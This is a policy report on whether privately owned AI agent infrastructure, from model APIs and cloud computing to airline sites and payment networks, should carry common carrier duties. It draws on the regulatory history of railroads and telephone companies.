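# Should Privately Built AI Agent Infrastructure Carry Common Carrier Duties?

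## What is AI agent infrastructure, and what would a common carrier duty require of it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions in software, such as browsing, buying or writing code. Agent infrastructure is what an agent needs from outside itself to act: access to a large AI model, the computers that run the model, the protocols programs use to exchange data, and the marketplaces, phones, websites and payment systems the agent acts through. Private firms own most of it, and many of them also sell their own agents. A common carrier is a business that must by law serve everyone who makes a reasonable request, on just and nondiscriminatory terms. Railroads and telephone companies are the standard examples. Whether the owners of agent infrastructure should have similar duties became a practical question in 2025 and 2026, when agents began to shop on behalf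 of ordinary people and some owners began to refuse them access.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed the concept in a narrower form, as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with and affect their surroundings. Examples include IDs for agents, links between an agent and a legally responsible person, and tools for undoing an agent's mistakes. The paper compares these to traffic lights and roundabouts, as opposed to driver training. It expressly excludes the systems that let an agent run, such as cloud computing, and counts the model as part of the agent.

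In this report, "AI agent infrastructure" also covers commercial inputs: model access, computing power, marketplaces and the interfaces of large platforms. They affect access because a company may build its agent on a model rented from one competitor, in a data center owned by another. Chan and colleagues wrote mainly for people who might build new infrastructure, while the dispute over common carriage is about who may use infrastructure that already has an owner.

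### One trip, seven layers

Suppose a small company sells a booking agent but owns no model or data center. A customer in Chicago asks the agent for a flight to Denver on Friday and two nights near the convention center, for no more than $700 in total. The agent has to get through seven layers of infrastructure, and the owner of each could refuse it, slow it down, overcharge it, or favor the owner's own product over it (self-preferencing).

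An agent first needs computing power. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, each get their own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that the first release in September went only to Pro subscribers because the feature needs a lot of computing. So even a firm's own customers may have to wait for capacity. The small company rents its capacity, most likely from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which sell agents too. In a shortage, the cloud provider could decline the company's order, raise the price, or run its own jobs first. The customer would notice only that the small company's agent took four minutes to make a booking that another agent could make in one.

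Next comes the model provider, a firm that sells developers access to a large AI model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another's service. The booking agent sends the model the customer's request and a page of flights, gets back the next step, carries it out, and sends the result for another round. Booking one trip can take dozens of these calls. The provider can close the account, cap the number of calls per minute, charge a rival full price for what its own agent gets at cost, or keep its best model for itself. Anthropic cut the coding agent Windsurf's access to its models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. This is the case study in a report, described by Vanderbilt Law School, that calls for a neutrality rule. OpenAI's dots run on OpenAI's own model, so they don't face this risk.

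The agent now needs hotel and flight data in a form that software can use, which is what protocols provide. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. The trade publication PhocusWire describes a product that uses it to offer hotel inventory to AI applications. For purchases, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google has a rival, the Universal Commerce Protocol. A Stripe representative told PhocusWire that these protocols are all open source. Anyone may implement an open protocol without permission or a fee, so it is hard for an owner to refuse access outright at this layer. The owner can still disadvantage rivals by writing the next version to suit its own agent, or by controlling a service that sits beside the protocol. For example, advice in PhocusWire urged travel companies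 to become bookable through the open Agentic Commerce Protocol and findable through product feeds that belong to OpenAI.

Marketplaces such as Booking.com and Expedia hold the rooms and seats, or at least the listings. They matter even to the largest AI firms. OpenAI dropped a plan for direct bookings inside ChatGPT and chose to route customers to companies like these, and shares in Booking.com and Expedia rose by around 10 percent, according to Travel News' *ChatGPT shifts travel bookings to OTAs*. A marketplace could deny the small company's agent a connection, take a larger commission from it, or show it fewer rooms. An agent can also disfavour a seller. Meta's agent Muse can book some flights through Duffel, a British company with an API into airline systems, or in a browser on the airline's own site. When PhocusWire asked Muse why a traveller would pick Duffel, Muse replied that it "is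 usually the smoother route". That may be true, but the answer influences bookings and few travellers can check it.

If the customer uses the agent on a phone, Apple or Google owns the operating system, and each has its own assistant. Either company could keep the agent out of its app store, stop it from running in the background, take a commission on subscriptions, or let only its own assistant read the screen and operate other apps. Even without a ban, a customer who has to reopen the app at every step will soon go back to the assistant that came with the phone.

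The agent can use the airline's website much as a person does, by clicking through pages. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*, a reporter describes watching Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, do this on Southwest's site. It picked the fare class, filled in the reporter's details, paused for confirmation and paid with the card saved in the reporter's frequent flyer account.

The customer flying from Chicago to Denver may be unable to book through an outside AI agent on United, which has hubs in both cities. On November 11, 2026, United became the first US airline to say it would ban such agents from booking, according to Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*. The policy extends to travel agencies and aggregators, so agents can't avoid it by using the marketplace layer. The new contract terms, reproduced by Schlappig (2026) in *United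 Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, cover AI-enabled browsers and apply "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so Comet's pause for confirmation would make no difference. United also reserved the right to cancel reservations made this way, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*.

United's stated reasons are about safety. Customers who give an agent their passwords may expose personal data, and the agent may buy the wrong thing or spend their miles. Federal rules also require passengers to confirm that their bags hold no banned items, but this only partly supports the policy, because passengers confirm it at check-in and the ban covers buying the ticket. United also has a commercial reason. Cross reports that its chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between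 the airline and its customers. Aviation Week has raised a similar worry about airlines in general, that they could give AI agents too much power in return for short-term sales, as hotels once did with online travel agencies. United's statement refers to "unauthorized" agents, which leaves it free to let in the ones it prefers.

The last layer is payment. Banks, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and processors such as Stripe own it, and they built it on the assumption that a person presses the button. Google launched AP2, a protocol for agent payments, in 2025 because existing systems cannot securely confirm that an agent is genuine or has authority to spend, which leaves it unclear who is liable when a purchase goes wrong. A bank might therefore decline an agent's charge as suspected fraud, without meaning to harm anyone's business. Stripe addresses the problem with a payment token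 that works only once. A processor could also charge more for agents' transactions, or make its own tokens the only cheap option. Unlike the small company, OpenAI has a feature, Wallet, that completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves. Ortiz reports that it is now reaching American subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan.

### Five duties that people often run together

Calls for common carriage tend to bundle several obligations. They do different work, and an owner could meet one while breaking another.

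| Duty | What the owner must do | On the Chicago to Denver trip |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Accept any reasonable request for service | United sells the agent a ticket |
| Nondiscrimination | Treat similarly situated customers alike in price, speed, quality and access | The cloud provider runs the small company's agent as promptly as its own |
| Reasonable prices | Charge no more than a just rate | The marketplace takes a commission that bears some relation to its costs |
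| Interoperability | Provide a usable interface so that other firms' products work with its own | The phone's operating system lets the agent add the flight to the calendar |
| Structural separation | Stay out of the business that depends on the facility | The model provider sells no booking agent |

The first three are the core of common carriage. *Should Internet Platforms Be Classified as Common Carriers?* (Howell, 2024) lists them along with service quality and safety. A legislature could impose interoperability or structural separation on a firm without making it a common carrier.

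United's policy shows why the distinction matters. If the airline shuts out every outside agent, it treats them all alike, so a rule that only forbade discrimination among them would allow the policy. A duty to serve would require the airline to let them in, but without control over price, the airline could get around that duty by charging agents $500 a booking. Structural separation addresses the owner's motive, since a model provider with no booking agent of its own has much less reason to hinder someone else's.

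Most of the difficulty in applying a nondiscrimination duty is deciding who is "similarly situated". If an agent using United's site is in the same situation as the customer who sent it, the airline must let it in on the same terms. If not, the airline may treat it differently, perhaps by sending it through a separate interface. Chan and colleagues propose something similar called agent channels, which would keep agents' traffic apart from everyone else's. Such a channel could be faster and simpler for agents than a website designed for people, and the owner could shut it in an emergency without locking people out. But it could also be slow, expensive and missing half the fares, which would raise the question of discrimination again.

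Howell argues that common carriage rules may suit the movement of physical goods, and perhaps a single service such as voice telephony, but are a poor fit for businesses that make money by prioritising some content over other content. This objection is strong for the marketplace layer, where one hotel has to be listed first and equal treatment can only mean applying the same ranking rule to all. It is much weaker for computing power, because one customer's job is much like another's.

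### How a business becomes a common carrier

American law has no single agreed test. Three grounds come up repeatedly.

The oldest ground for the duty is that a business holds itself out to the public, meaning that it offers its service to anyone. *Off the Rails*, a 2024 law review article by Ray, traces this ground to the English law of public callings, which over time narrowed to carriers and innkeepers. Travellers were at the mercy of both, and courts required these businesses to serve everyone who applied. This law clearly covers the flight and the hotel in the Denver trip. On Ray's reading, it does not cover the software between the customer and those businesses, because the test applies only to carrying people or physical goods and to lodging travellers. On a looser reading, a model provider that publishes its prices and opens an account for anyone with a credit card looks much like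 a business that holds itself out, although its terms of use will normally reserve a right to refuse service.

A second ground is market power over something people cannot do without. Justice Clarence Thomas listed market power among the usual justifications in a 2021 opinion. Ray would drop it. He blames *Munn v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court's nineteenth-century decision on grain elevators, for stretching the category to any property in whose use the public has an interest. He would ask, more narrowly, whether the business accepted something that only government can give, such as a legal monopoly, the power to take land, or public money. A dominant cloud provider could easily pass the market power test and fail Ray's. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026), who favours this kind of regulation, describes the historical test as closer to a family resemblance than a checklist.

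The remaining ground is a statute. Congress can declare that a class of business is a common carrier, as it did for telephone companies. The Communications Act's definition is circular, though, since it defines a common carrier as "any person engaged as a common carrier for hire". Ray accepts that such definitions apply within their own statutes but denies that they change the common law.

Whether the duty comes from common law or statute also determines who can start a case. A statutory duty requires a legislature to act first, but Ray notes that if the common law already makes a business a common carrier, a customer it turns away can sue without new legislation.

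A business that meets none of these tests engages in private carriage. It carries only its own goods, or those of customers it selects, and owes nobody else service. A supermarket chain that runs trucks between its own warehouses is a private carrier, and so is a trucker with two or three long-term contracts. A carrier's status can change with its conduct. American aviation regulators treat an operator who flies for a few chosen customers as private, but one who signs so many contracts that he seems willing to fly for anybody as common. A firm can also be both. United Airlines is a common carrier toward its passengers but deals with their software as a private party, on whatever terms it likes. Most owners of agent infrastructure also deal with outside agents as private parties.

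Safety and market concentration both bear on whether that should change. Chan and colleagues point out that restricting what an agent can interact with also limits the damage it can do, and an owner with a duty to serve would have less freedom to impose such restrictions. But when the owner of a layer also sells agents, refusing a rival's agent on safety grounds removes a competitor as well as a risk, and enough refusals could leave a few firms in control of both the agents and the infrastructure they run on.

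## How did railroads become common carriers, and what did the duties change?

Railroads were common carriers almost from the start. The first commercial lines in the United States opened in 1830. Ray recounts that a New York court said the next year that a railroad would be liable if it refused, without a reasonable excuse, to carry someone who paid the usual fare. The legislature had not written that duty into law. The court treated it as part of a bargain in which the state had given the railroad the power to take private land, which the state could do only for a public use.

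Railroads also inherited the older duties of ferrymen, wagoners and innkeepers. In 1348 the King's Bench in England held a ferryman liable for a horse that died because he had overloaded his boat, even without a formal contract. Later judges made carriers pay for lost goods even after a robbery, since a dishonest carrier could arrange the robbery himself. In 1835 an English court ruled that an innkeeper could not turn away a traveller for arriving after midnight, when a traveller most needs a bed. Judges explained the carrier's duty to serve much less fully, and Ray finds that most assumed it, perhaps because the law had long grouped carriers with innkeepers.

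Some courts already required equal treatment when railroads became notorious for favouritism. In 1874 a New Jersey court ruled against the Pennsylvania Railroad for giving some companies better rates than others. But a shipper had to discover that a competitor was paying less, then pay for a lawsuit against a much larger company.

### Munn and the grain elevators

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court decided whether a legislature could go further and cap the price. Chicago's grain elevators were huge warehouses between the railway tracks and the river harbor, and grain from seven or eight western states passed through them on its way east. Nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators, agreed on storage rates every year and printed them in the newspapers. An 1871 Illinois law required a license and capped the storage charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn &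 Scott charged more and had no license, and a Chicago court fined the firm $100.

The Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Morrison Waite's opinion drew on the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale, who held that property "affected with a public interest," such as the only wharf in a port, is no longer purely private. Waite reasoned that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll on every bushel, so the state could limit the toll. The limit applied even though Munn & Scott had built the elevator with its own money before the law existed. Waite wrote that an owner who disliked the terms could stop offering the service, and that voters, not judges, would have to correct a legislature that abused the power.

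Justice Stephen Field wrote in dissent that the public had no more interest in buildings that store grain than in buildings that house families, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Munn vs Illinois*. Waite's principle does have an obvious weakness, because almost any large business affects the public. One of the main English precedents, from 1810, involved a dock company with a legal monopoly on storing untaxed wine. Munn & Scott had no legal monopoly, but its handful of competitors all charged the same price. The Court had moved from monopolies that government grants to monopolies that exist only in practice. That step is behind Ray's complaint about *Munn*, and duties on an AI company without a government franchise would depend on it too. The step was easier to defend for the elevators than Field allowed, because nine firms openly fixed prices and most of the region's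 grain had no other practical route.

### Rebates, short hauls and coal

Railroads mistreated their customers in several ways, including through secret rebates. A railroad would charge everyone the same official rate, then quietly return part of it to a favoured shipper. Suppose two mills each earn 20 cents on a barrel of flour, and one gets 25 cents a barrel back from the railroad. That mill can cut its price by 25 cents and earn what it did before, while the other would lose 5 cents on every barrel if it matched the price. The economist Arthur Hadley wrote in 1885 that such differences were "sufficient to cripple all smaller competitors". Open Markets Institute's *The Big Tech Extortion Racket* (2020) quotes him in arguing for similar rules today.

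Railroads also often charged more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same track. Several lines competed for freight between Chicago and New York, while a town along the way might have only one. Suppose a railroad charges $50 a carload from Chicago to New York and $70 to New York from an Ohio town on the same line, and a law then forbids it to charge more for the shorter trip. The invented figures below show what could happen.

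| What the railroad does | Chicago rate | Town rate | Carloads (Chicago + town) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges what it likes, before the law | $50 | $70 | 100 + 40 | $7,800 |
| Cuts the town's rate to $50 | $50 | $50 | 100 + 50 | $7,500 |
| Charges $60 for both, while rivals stay at $50 | $60 | $60 | 0 + 45 | $2,700 |
| Charges $60 for both, and rivals do the same | $60 | $60 | 90 + 45 | $8,100 |

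The last row is plausible if each rival has captive towns of its own, because the law then gives all of them a reason to raise their Chicago rates. The town's farmers pay less than before in every case. The railroad may lose money, or it may earn more for hauling fewer carloads because Chicago's shippers pay higher rates. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) showed formally in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* that the rule always lowers short-haul prices, and that it raises long-haul prices unless competition on the long route is so strong that no railroad can influence the price there.

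The third abuse came from railroads that competed with their own customers. Several lines in Pennsylvania owned coal mines. According to *The Present Status of the Commodities Clause of the Hepburn Act*, a law review note from the period, these railroads would not supply independent mines with enough cars to get their coal to market. The railroads also sold their own coal cheaply and made up the loss on freight, since cheaper coal meant more tons to haul. Independent mine owners had to sell, lease to a railroad or close.

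### How Congress tried to stop it

States had begun to regulate railroads, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that they could not control interstate rates. As *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out, a rate inside Illinois could ruin Iowa farmers who shipped to Chicago, and Iowa could not regulate that rate.

In 1887 the U.S. Congress passed the *Interstate Commerce Act*, which dealt with secret rates first. Every railroad had to print its rates in large type, keep copies at every depot and file them with a new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. It could not lawfully charge anyone more or less than the printed rate. A railroad had to give ten days' notice of an increase, but could cut a rate at once if it posted the change. A shipper no longer had to prove what everyone else was paying, because any rebate meant the railroad had charged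 less than its published rate.

The Act also banned any "undue or unreasonable preference", which could cover treatment, such as the supply of cars, as well as price. It banned pooling, in which competing lines shared traffic or revenue, and prohibited charging more for a short haul than for a longer one, but only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Railroads had to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but the Act did not require them to let other railroads use their tracks or terminals. Competition law later compelled some sharing of that kind, in the *Terminal Railroad* case of 1912.

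Enforcement was weaker than the rules. A shipper could complain to the Commission without showing direct damage, and the Commission could demand a railroad's books and order it to stop a violation. If the railroad ignored the order, the Commission had to go to court. It could set aside an unjust rate but could not set a new one, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. A railroad that lost a case over a 70-cent rate could then charge 69 cents. In the 1890s the courts also weakened the short-haul rule, and Congress tightened it in 1910 by deleting the phrase about similar circumstances.

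The Elkins Act of 1903 again targeted rebates. A single shipment below the published rate now proved a violation, as Fetter notes in *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*, and shippers who accepted rebates also faced fines. Many railroads welcomed the law because their largest customers had been pressuring them into giving discounts.

Favouritism then took other forms. In a 1905 speech quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Federal Regulation of the Railroads in U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt's Second Term*, Roosevelt warned that railroads could grant the same favours "in covert form", through private cars and terminal tracks. For example, a railroad could charge a big meatpacker the full published rate and then overpay to use the meatpacker's own refrigerated cars.

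Roosevelt got much of what he wanted in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which also made oil pipelines common carriers. The Commission could now set a maximum rate itself, and the rate took effect unless a court blocked it, so delay now helped shippers instead of railroads. vLex's *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* notes that this shifted the burden of appeal to the railroads.

The same Act contained the commodities clause, an early attempt at structural separation. From May 1908 a railroad could not carry across state lines any goods that it had produced or owned, or in which it had "any interest, direct or indirect". The clause exempted timber and supplies for the railroad's own use.

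In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the clause but decided that owning shares in a coal company did not count as an interest in its coal. The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad then set up a coal company and sold the stock to its own shareholders. The railroad sold its coal to the new company at the mine, mostly at 65 percent of the New York price, so that it no longer owned the coal when the train left. The coal company could buy from nobody else, and the railroad decided how much to deliver. A lower court accepted the arrangement, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1915, seven years after the clause took effect, because the coal company was not an independent buyer. The justices still said that common share ownership alone did not break the law. The Commission also refused to hear private complaints under the clause, so the independent mines could not enforce it there.

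### Who gained from the 1887 Act?

Regulatory capture is the idea that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In 1965 the historian Gabriel Kolko and the economist Paul MacAvoy made versions of this argument about the Interstate Commerce Commission. Railroads had formed cartels on the busy long-haul routes, but these kept failing because members cheated by giving secret discounts. A law that made every price public and punished discounts would stop the cheating at government expense. Long-haul rates did rise after 1887, but short-haul rates fell, which could support the older view that the Act protected shippers.

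Both facts fit the short-haul example above, so rates alone cannot show who gained. Gilligan and colleagues looked at share prices instead, assuming that investors would immediately price in any change in future profits. They took monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for coal mining companies, which depended on short hauls, and for five groups of railroads. After adjusting for changes in the stock market, industrial output, bank clearings and prices, they measured the remaining returns in the two months around the *Wabash* ruling and in April and May 1887, when the Commission began to apply the short-haul rule.

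Coal shares gained 15.8 percent over the two periods. Railroad shares gained 6.12 percent on average, which the team converted to $461.3 million in what it called a crude calculation. If the Act had worked by propping up cartels, the railroads whose cartels kept collapsing should have gained the most, but they did not. The gains were larger where railroads already earned high returns, which the team took as a sign of captive local markets. That suggests the Act helped railroads and short-haul shippers at the expense of long-haul shippers. But the team later found that the Commission's early readings of the short-haul rule reversed some of the railroads' gains, which fits poorly with the theory that the rule produced them.

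*Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (Prager, 1989) also found that the Act raised railroad share prices and that court rulings against the Commission in the 1890s lowered them. Prager sees this as support for regulatory capture. Investors do seem to have thought a weaker Commission was bad for railroads.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these studies. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, ran similar tests on twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that the tests had little ability to detect any effect, because investors usually saw the change coming. Investors may also have expected federal railroad regulation before the *Wabash* ruling. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, conclude from the debates in Congress that, even before the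 Court ruled, some kind of railroad bill was going to pass. If so, the jump in late 1886 reflects either something narrower than the arrival of regulation or another event in those two months.

Poole and Rosenthal analyzed votes in the House of Representatives between 1878 and 1887. In July 1886 the House preferred a harsher bill, sponsored by John Reagan of Texas, to a milder one by 134 votes to 104. Members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's bill 57 to 4. A member's general voting record predicted these votes better than the amount of railroad capital or the value of farmland in the member's district. That counts against the idea that railroads wrote the law, as does the ban on pooling, which railroads opposed. It is weaker evidence about who benefited afterwards, since a law can benefit people who opposed it.

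The case for regulatory capture is stronger in the twentieth century. By the 1930s unregulated trucks were undercutting the railroads. According to *Sunsetting the ICC*, Congress put trucks under the Commission in 1935 and added domestic water transport in 1940. It could instead have loosened the rules on railroads. Congress had written its rules to protect customers from a monopoly, but they now protected the railroads, which had lost that monopoly, from competitors.

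### Loosening the rules in 1980

The ban on discrimination had also made it hard to charge different prices even when costs differed. Moving 1,000 carloads costs much less in trains of 40 or 60 cars than one car at a time. But before 1980, according to Regulation's *Track Record* (1987), a railroad had to prove to the Commission, under court-like rules of evidence, that each difference in rates matched a difference in costs. Few discounts were worth that trouble. *Slow Train Coming?* (Scribner 2013), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, blames a century of such regulation for nearly ruining the industry.

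The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads set most rates themselves and sign confidential contracts with individual shippers. This reversed the 1887 principle that every customer should see every price. Regulators kept the power to review rates where a railroad dominates a market and charges well above its costs. Congress also kept the duty to serve, including for hazardous freight that railroads would rather refuse.

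Studies by Burton in 1993 and Wilson in 1994 found that deregulation lowered rail rates, despite fears that railroads would raise them, as summarized in *The Trade-off Strategy between Railroads and Customers* (2021). An early study, *The Costs of Price Regulation*, found neither the lower rates nor the large shift of traffic from trucks back to railroads that economists had predicted. It estimated that the old regulation had cost roughly $90 million a year, far less than earlier estimates. The later studies had more years of data, and I would expect contracts and longer trains to take time to affect prices.

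Scribner credits deregulation with the industry's recovery, and railroads that could price freely did find it easier to pay for neglected track. But they also merged and abandoned unprofitable lines in the same years, so the recovery cannot be credited to pricing freedom alone. The gains were uneven. The short-haul rule had been meant to protect captive shippers, those with only one railroad to use, and in a 2002 study Ellig was still looking for a remedy for the unreasonable rates they paid.

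### What carries over to software

*Essential Platforms*, a law article that favours access rules, calls digital platforms "the railroads of the modern era". The comparison is strongest for owners that compete with their customers. A railroad with coal mines had a reason to leave a rival mine short of cars, and a model provider with a booking agent has the same reason to limit a rival's calls to the model. The provider could also copy the railroads' pricing by selling its agent cheaply and earning the money back on model access that its rivals have to buy. It could easily copy the Lackawanna's coal company too, by moving its agent into a separate company with the same investors and an exclusive contract. A separation rule would therefore have to cover agents that the provider controls as well as those it owns.

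Hidden discrimination carries over to AI as well, and is probably harder to catch. Model providers already publish prices, so a publication rule like that of 1887 would add little by itself. Any favours would come as faster responses, higher usage limits or earlier access to a new model. A mine owner could count the cars that failed to arrive, but a developer cannot see the queue its requests wait in. The provider's own records would show any favouritism, so the Commission's power to inspect the books is more useful here than its printed tariffs.

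The railroads' local monopoly has a weaker parallel in AI, because a developer can often switch model providers by changing some code, while a farmer in a one-railroad town could not move the farm. Werbach argues in *Is Uber a Common Carrier?* that a digital service can resemble a utility without a legal monopoly, and that for its users the service itself is the network, whatever infrastructure it runs on. If that is right, equal access to computing power would not help an agent that a marketplace or airline blocks.

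Freight was also far more uniform than computing work. The 1887 Act compared charges for "a like kind of traffic", and one carload of coal is much like another. Two requests to the same model can differ a hundredfold in the computing they need, and the model may be withdrawn within a year. A regulator that had to approve every price difference would repeat the problem railroads had before 1980. A more practical rule would let a provider charge less for bulk or overnight work, as long as every customer who accepts the same terms, including the provider's own agent, pays the same price.

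## Why did telephone companies carry these duties while internet providers lost them?

Congress made interstate telephone and telegraph companies common carriers in 1910, when the Mann-Elkins Act added them to the railroad law and put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress never named internet providers as common carriers. Their status has depended on how regulators and judges interpret two definitions from 1996, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court interpreted them in the providers' favour. AI models fit the definition of a common carrier even less well than internet access does.

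Some of the duties were older than the 1910 law. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate subcommittee that the company Samuel Morse set up in 1846 to sell telegraph service had a bylaw promising that "the first to come shall be first served". Only government messages in an emergency and a few others could be sent out of turn. The rule was meant partly to curb speculators, who could trade on news that reached them first. New York wrote it into law in 1848. In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph law to the new telephone by adding "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph.

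### A protected monopoly in return for service to everyone

After Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent telephone companies opened. Many could not connect to Bell's network, so shops in some towns needed two telephones to reach all their customers. AT&T, Bell's parent company, bought rivals and kept others off its long-distance lines. In December 1913, with AT&T facing an antitrust suit, its vice president Nathan Kingsbury promised the attorney general that the company would stop buying competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. This promise, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, did not require competing networks in the same town to connect with each other. In 1921 Congress allowed mergers again with the Commission's approval, and the duplicate networks gradually disappeared.

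Regulators came to accept a local monopoly and, in return, expected the company to serve everyone in its territory at regulated and fairly uniform prices. The monopoly helped keep those prices uniform. For example, a company might have 80 city customers who each cost $10 a month to serve and 20 farm customers who each cost $60. It would break even by charging everyone $20. If a rival could serve only the city and charge $15, it would take the 80 city customers, and the original company would have to charge the farms $60 to break even.

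Uniform pricing is also in tension with nondiscrimination, since the city customers pay twice what it costs to serve them. *Common Carriage's Domain* (Yoo, 2018), a law article sceptical of common carriage, notes that the Supreme Court has called this "state-sanctioned discrimination". No government has promised AI companies freedom from competition, so the argument that they owe universal service in return is weak. The case for equal treatment doesn't depend on that bargain. Yoo himself notes that the law put common carrier duties on taxis, inns and trucks, which had plenty of competitors.

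The Communications Act of 1934 moved telephone regulation from the railroad regulator to a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Title II of the Act sets out the core common carrier duties: to serve, charge reasonable prices and treat customers alike.

Yoo argues that equal treatment achieves little without price controls, because a company that competes with its customers can overcharge itself, much as the coal railroads did. Suppose a model provider spends $1 on computing for each trip an agent books, and charges every agent $10, including its own. Its own agent sells the service to travellers for $8. The agent business loses $2 a trip on paper, but the model business gains $9, so the company makes $7. A rival that pays $10 would lose money by matching the $8 price, even though the provider charges everyone the same.

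### The line between transmission and computing

By the 1960s telephone companies wanted to sell computing over their own lines, in competition with data firms that had to rent those lines from them. The FCC dealt with this in three long proceedings, the Computer Inquiries. The first, which ended in 1971, let most telephone companies sell data processing only through a separate company with its own books, staff and equipment. The FCC also had to decide case by case whether a mixed service was mainly communication or mainly computing, which became harder as telephone companies added more computers to the network.

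In 1980, Computer II replaced that judgment with a simpler distinction. Basic service was pure transmission, such as an ordinary telephone call, and enhanced service was anything more, even just letting a customer look up stored information. Only basic service stayed under Title II. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary, and companies that owned lines had to sell transmission to rival data firms on the same terms they gave their own data businesses.

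In Computer III, in 1986, the FCC dropped the requirement for separate subsidiaries because it had decided that they cost too much. A telephone company could not, for example, build voicemail into the equipment that already handled its calls. In place of separation, the FCC required telephone companies to give rivals interfaces comparable to the ones their own enhanced services used, and to split their basic service into components that others could buy separately. In 1990 and 1994, an appeals court found the FCC's reasons for giving up separation inadequate, partly because the FCC had not shown that it could catch favouritism by other means.

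These rules probably helped the early internet. More than 90 percent of American households that went online in the late 1990s dialled in over a telephone line, according to *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the Sixth Circuit appeals court's ruling on internet providers. The firms that gave them access typically owned no lines, but they could rent them and sell internet access to the telephone company's own customers. It also helped that the telephone companies were slow to see the internet as a business worth defending.

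The basic and enhanced categories provide no legal basis for imposing common carrier duties on AI agents. The 1996 Telecommunications Act turned those categories into "telecommunications service" and "information service", and defined telecommunications as carrying what the customer sends "without change in the form or content". A model that receives a page of flights and returns a recommendation has changed the content, and so has the agent that acts on it. Both are information services. Even the FCC's 2024 order, an ambitious attempt to regulate internet providers, listed "machine learning capabilities" among the things that information services do.

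The economic idea behind the distinction fits better. Computer II separated an input that everyone needed from the services competing to use it, and access to a model is such an input for the small company with the booking agent. But a telephone line did much the same job in 1980 as in 1960, while model providers keep moving the agent's work into the model. A developer may write software that plans a trip in steps, then find six months later that the newest model does the planning itself. If a regulator defined the basic service as text in and text out, customers would soon stop buying that service.

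The Computer III approach avoids part of this problem by comparing the access a provider gives its own agent with the access it gives rivals, so the regulator does not have to settle what a model is. If the provider's booking agent can call a faster version of the model, rivals must be able to call it too. But opening the interface would not remove the advantage a provider gains by training its model on its own agent's way of working.

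Complicated interfaces also give an unwilling owner many ways to obstruct rivals. When the FCC required AT&T to connect rival long-distance companies to its local networks, the rivals complained that AT&T was slow to set up lines for their new customers and made those customers dial extra digits. One economist whom Yoo quotes said there were "a thousand ways" to hamper a competitor. An API is simpler than a telephone exchange, but its owner has similar room to delay rivals.

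### The NARUC test

The 1934 Act's definition of a common carrier is circular, so courts had to work out what the term means. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, did so in two cases brought by the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC). It held that a common carrier undertakes "to carry for all people indifferently", so a business that decides customer by customer whether to deal, and on what terms, is not one. The court asked whether the law compels the business to serve everyone and, if not, whether the nature of the business gives reason to expect that it will. A common carrier's customers must also choose for themselves what they send.

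A model provider would only partly fit the definition of a common carrier. Its open sign-up suggests that it serves all customers indifferently, but it also negotiates individual contracts with large customers. When it limits a powerful model to customers it has vetted, it makes the kind of individual decisions that characterize a private carrier. The rule that customers choose what they send is harder to meet, because the booking company writes the request but the provider's model composes the reply. A cloud provider that rents out computing power comes closer to meeting that rule, because it runs whatever software the customer loads.

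Yoo mainly objects that a firm can escape the test by announcing that it does not serve all comers. This is a weakness when a judge must decide whether a firm is already a carrier, but it matters less to a legislature, which can impose the duty even if the firm is not.

### Leasing the network to rivals

In 1996 Congress tried to end the local telephone monopolies. The new Act required established local companies to let competitors connect to their networks. It also required them to lease out parts of those networks, such as the wire to a customer's house or the switch that routed calls, wherever this was technically feasible. A competitor could lease all the parts and sell telephone service without owning any wires.

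The FCC told states to base lease prices on what an efficient network would cost to build new, instead of what the local company had spent. Economists tend to prefer that measure because it gives a rival the right signal about whether to lease or build. Yoo complains that it leads experts to argue at length over the cost of a network that doesn't exist.

New competitors did enter the market. By the FCC's counts, their share of American telephone lines rose from about 4 percent at the end of 1999 to about 18 percent at the end of 2004, and they leased more than half of those lines from the companies they competed with. But this competition did not last once the rule ended. After a court defeat, the FCC decided at the end of 2004 to phase out the leasing of complete sets of network parts for homes and small businesses. Within about two months, two of the established local companies, SBC and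 Verizon, had agreed to buy AT&T and MCI, the biggest firms that had relied on this leasing. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) notes that the old AT&T, broken up by an antitrust case, has in key respects reassembled itself.

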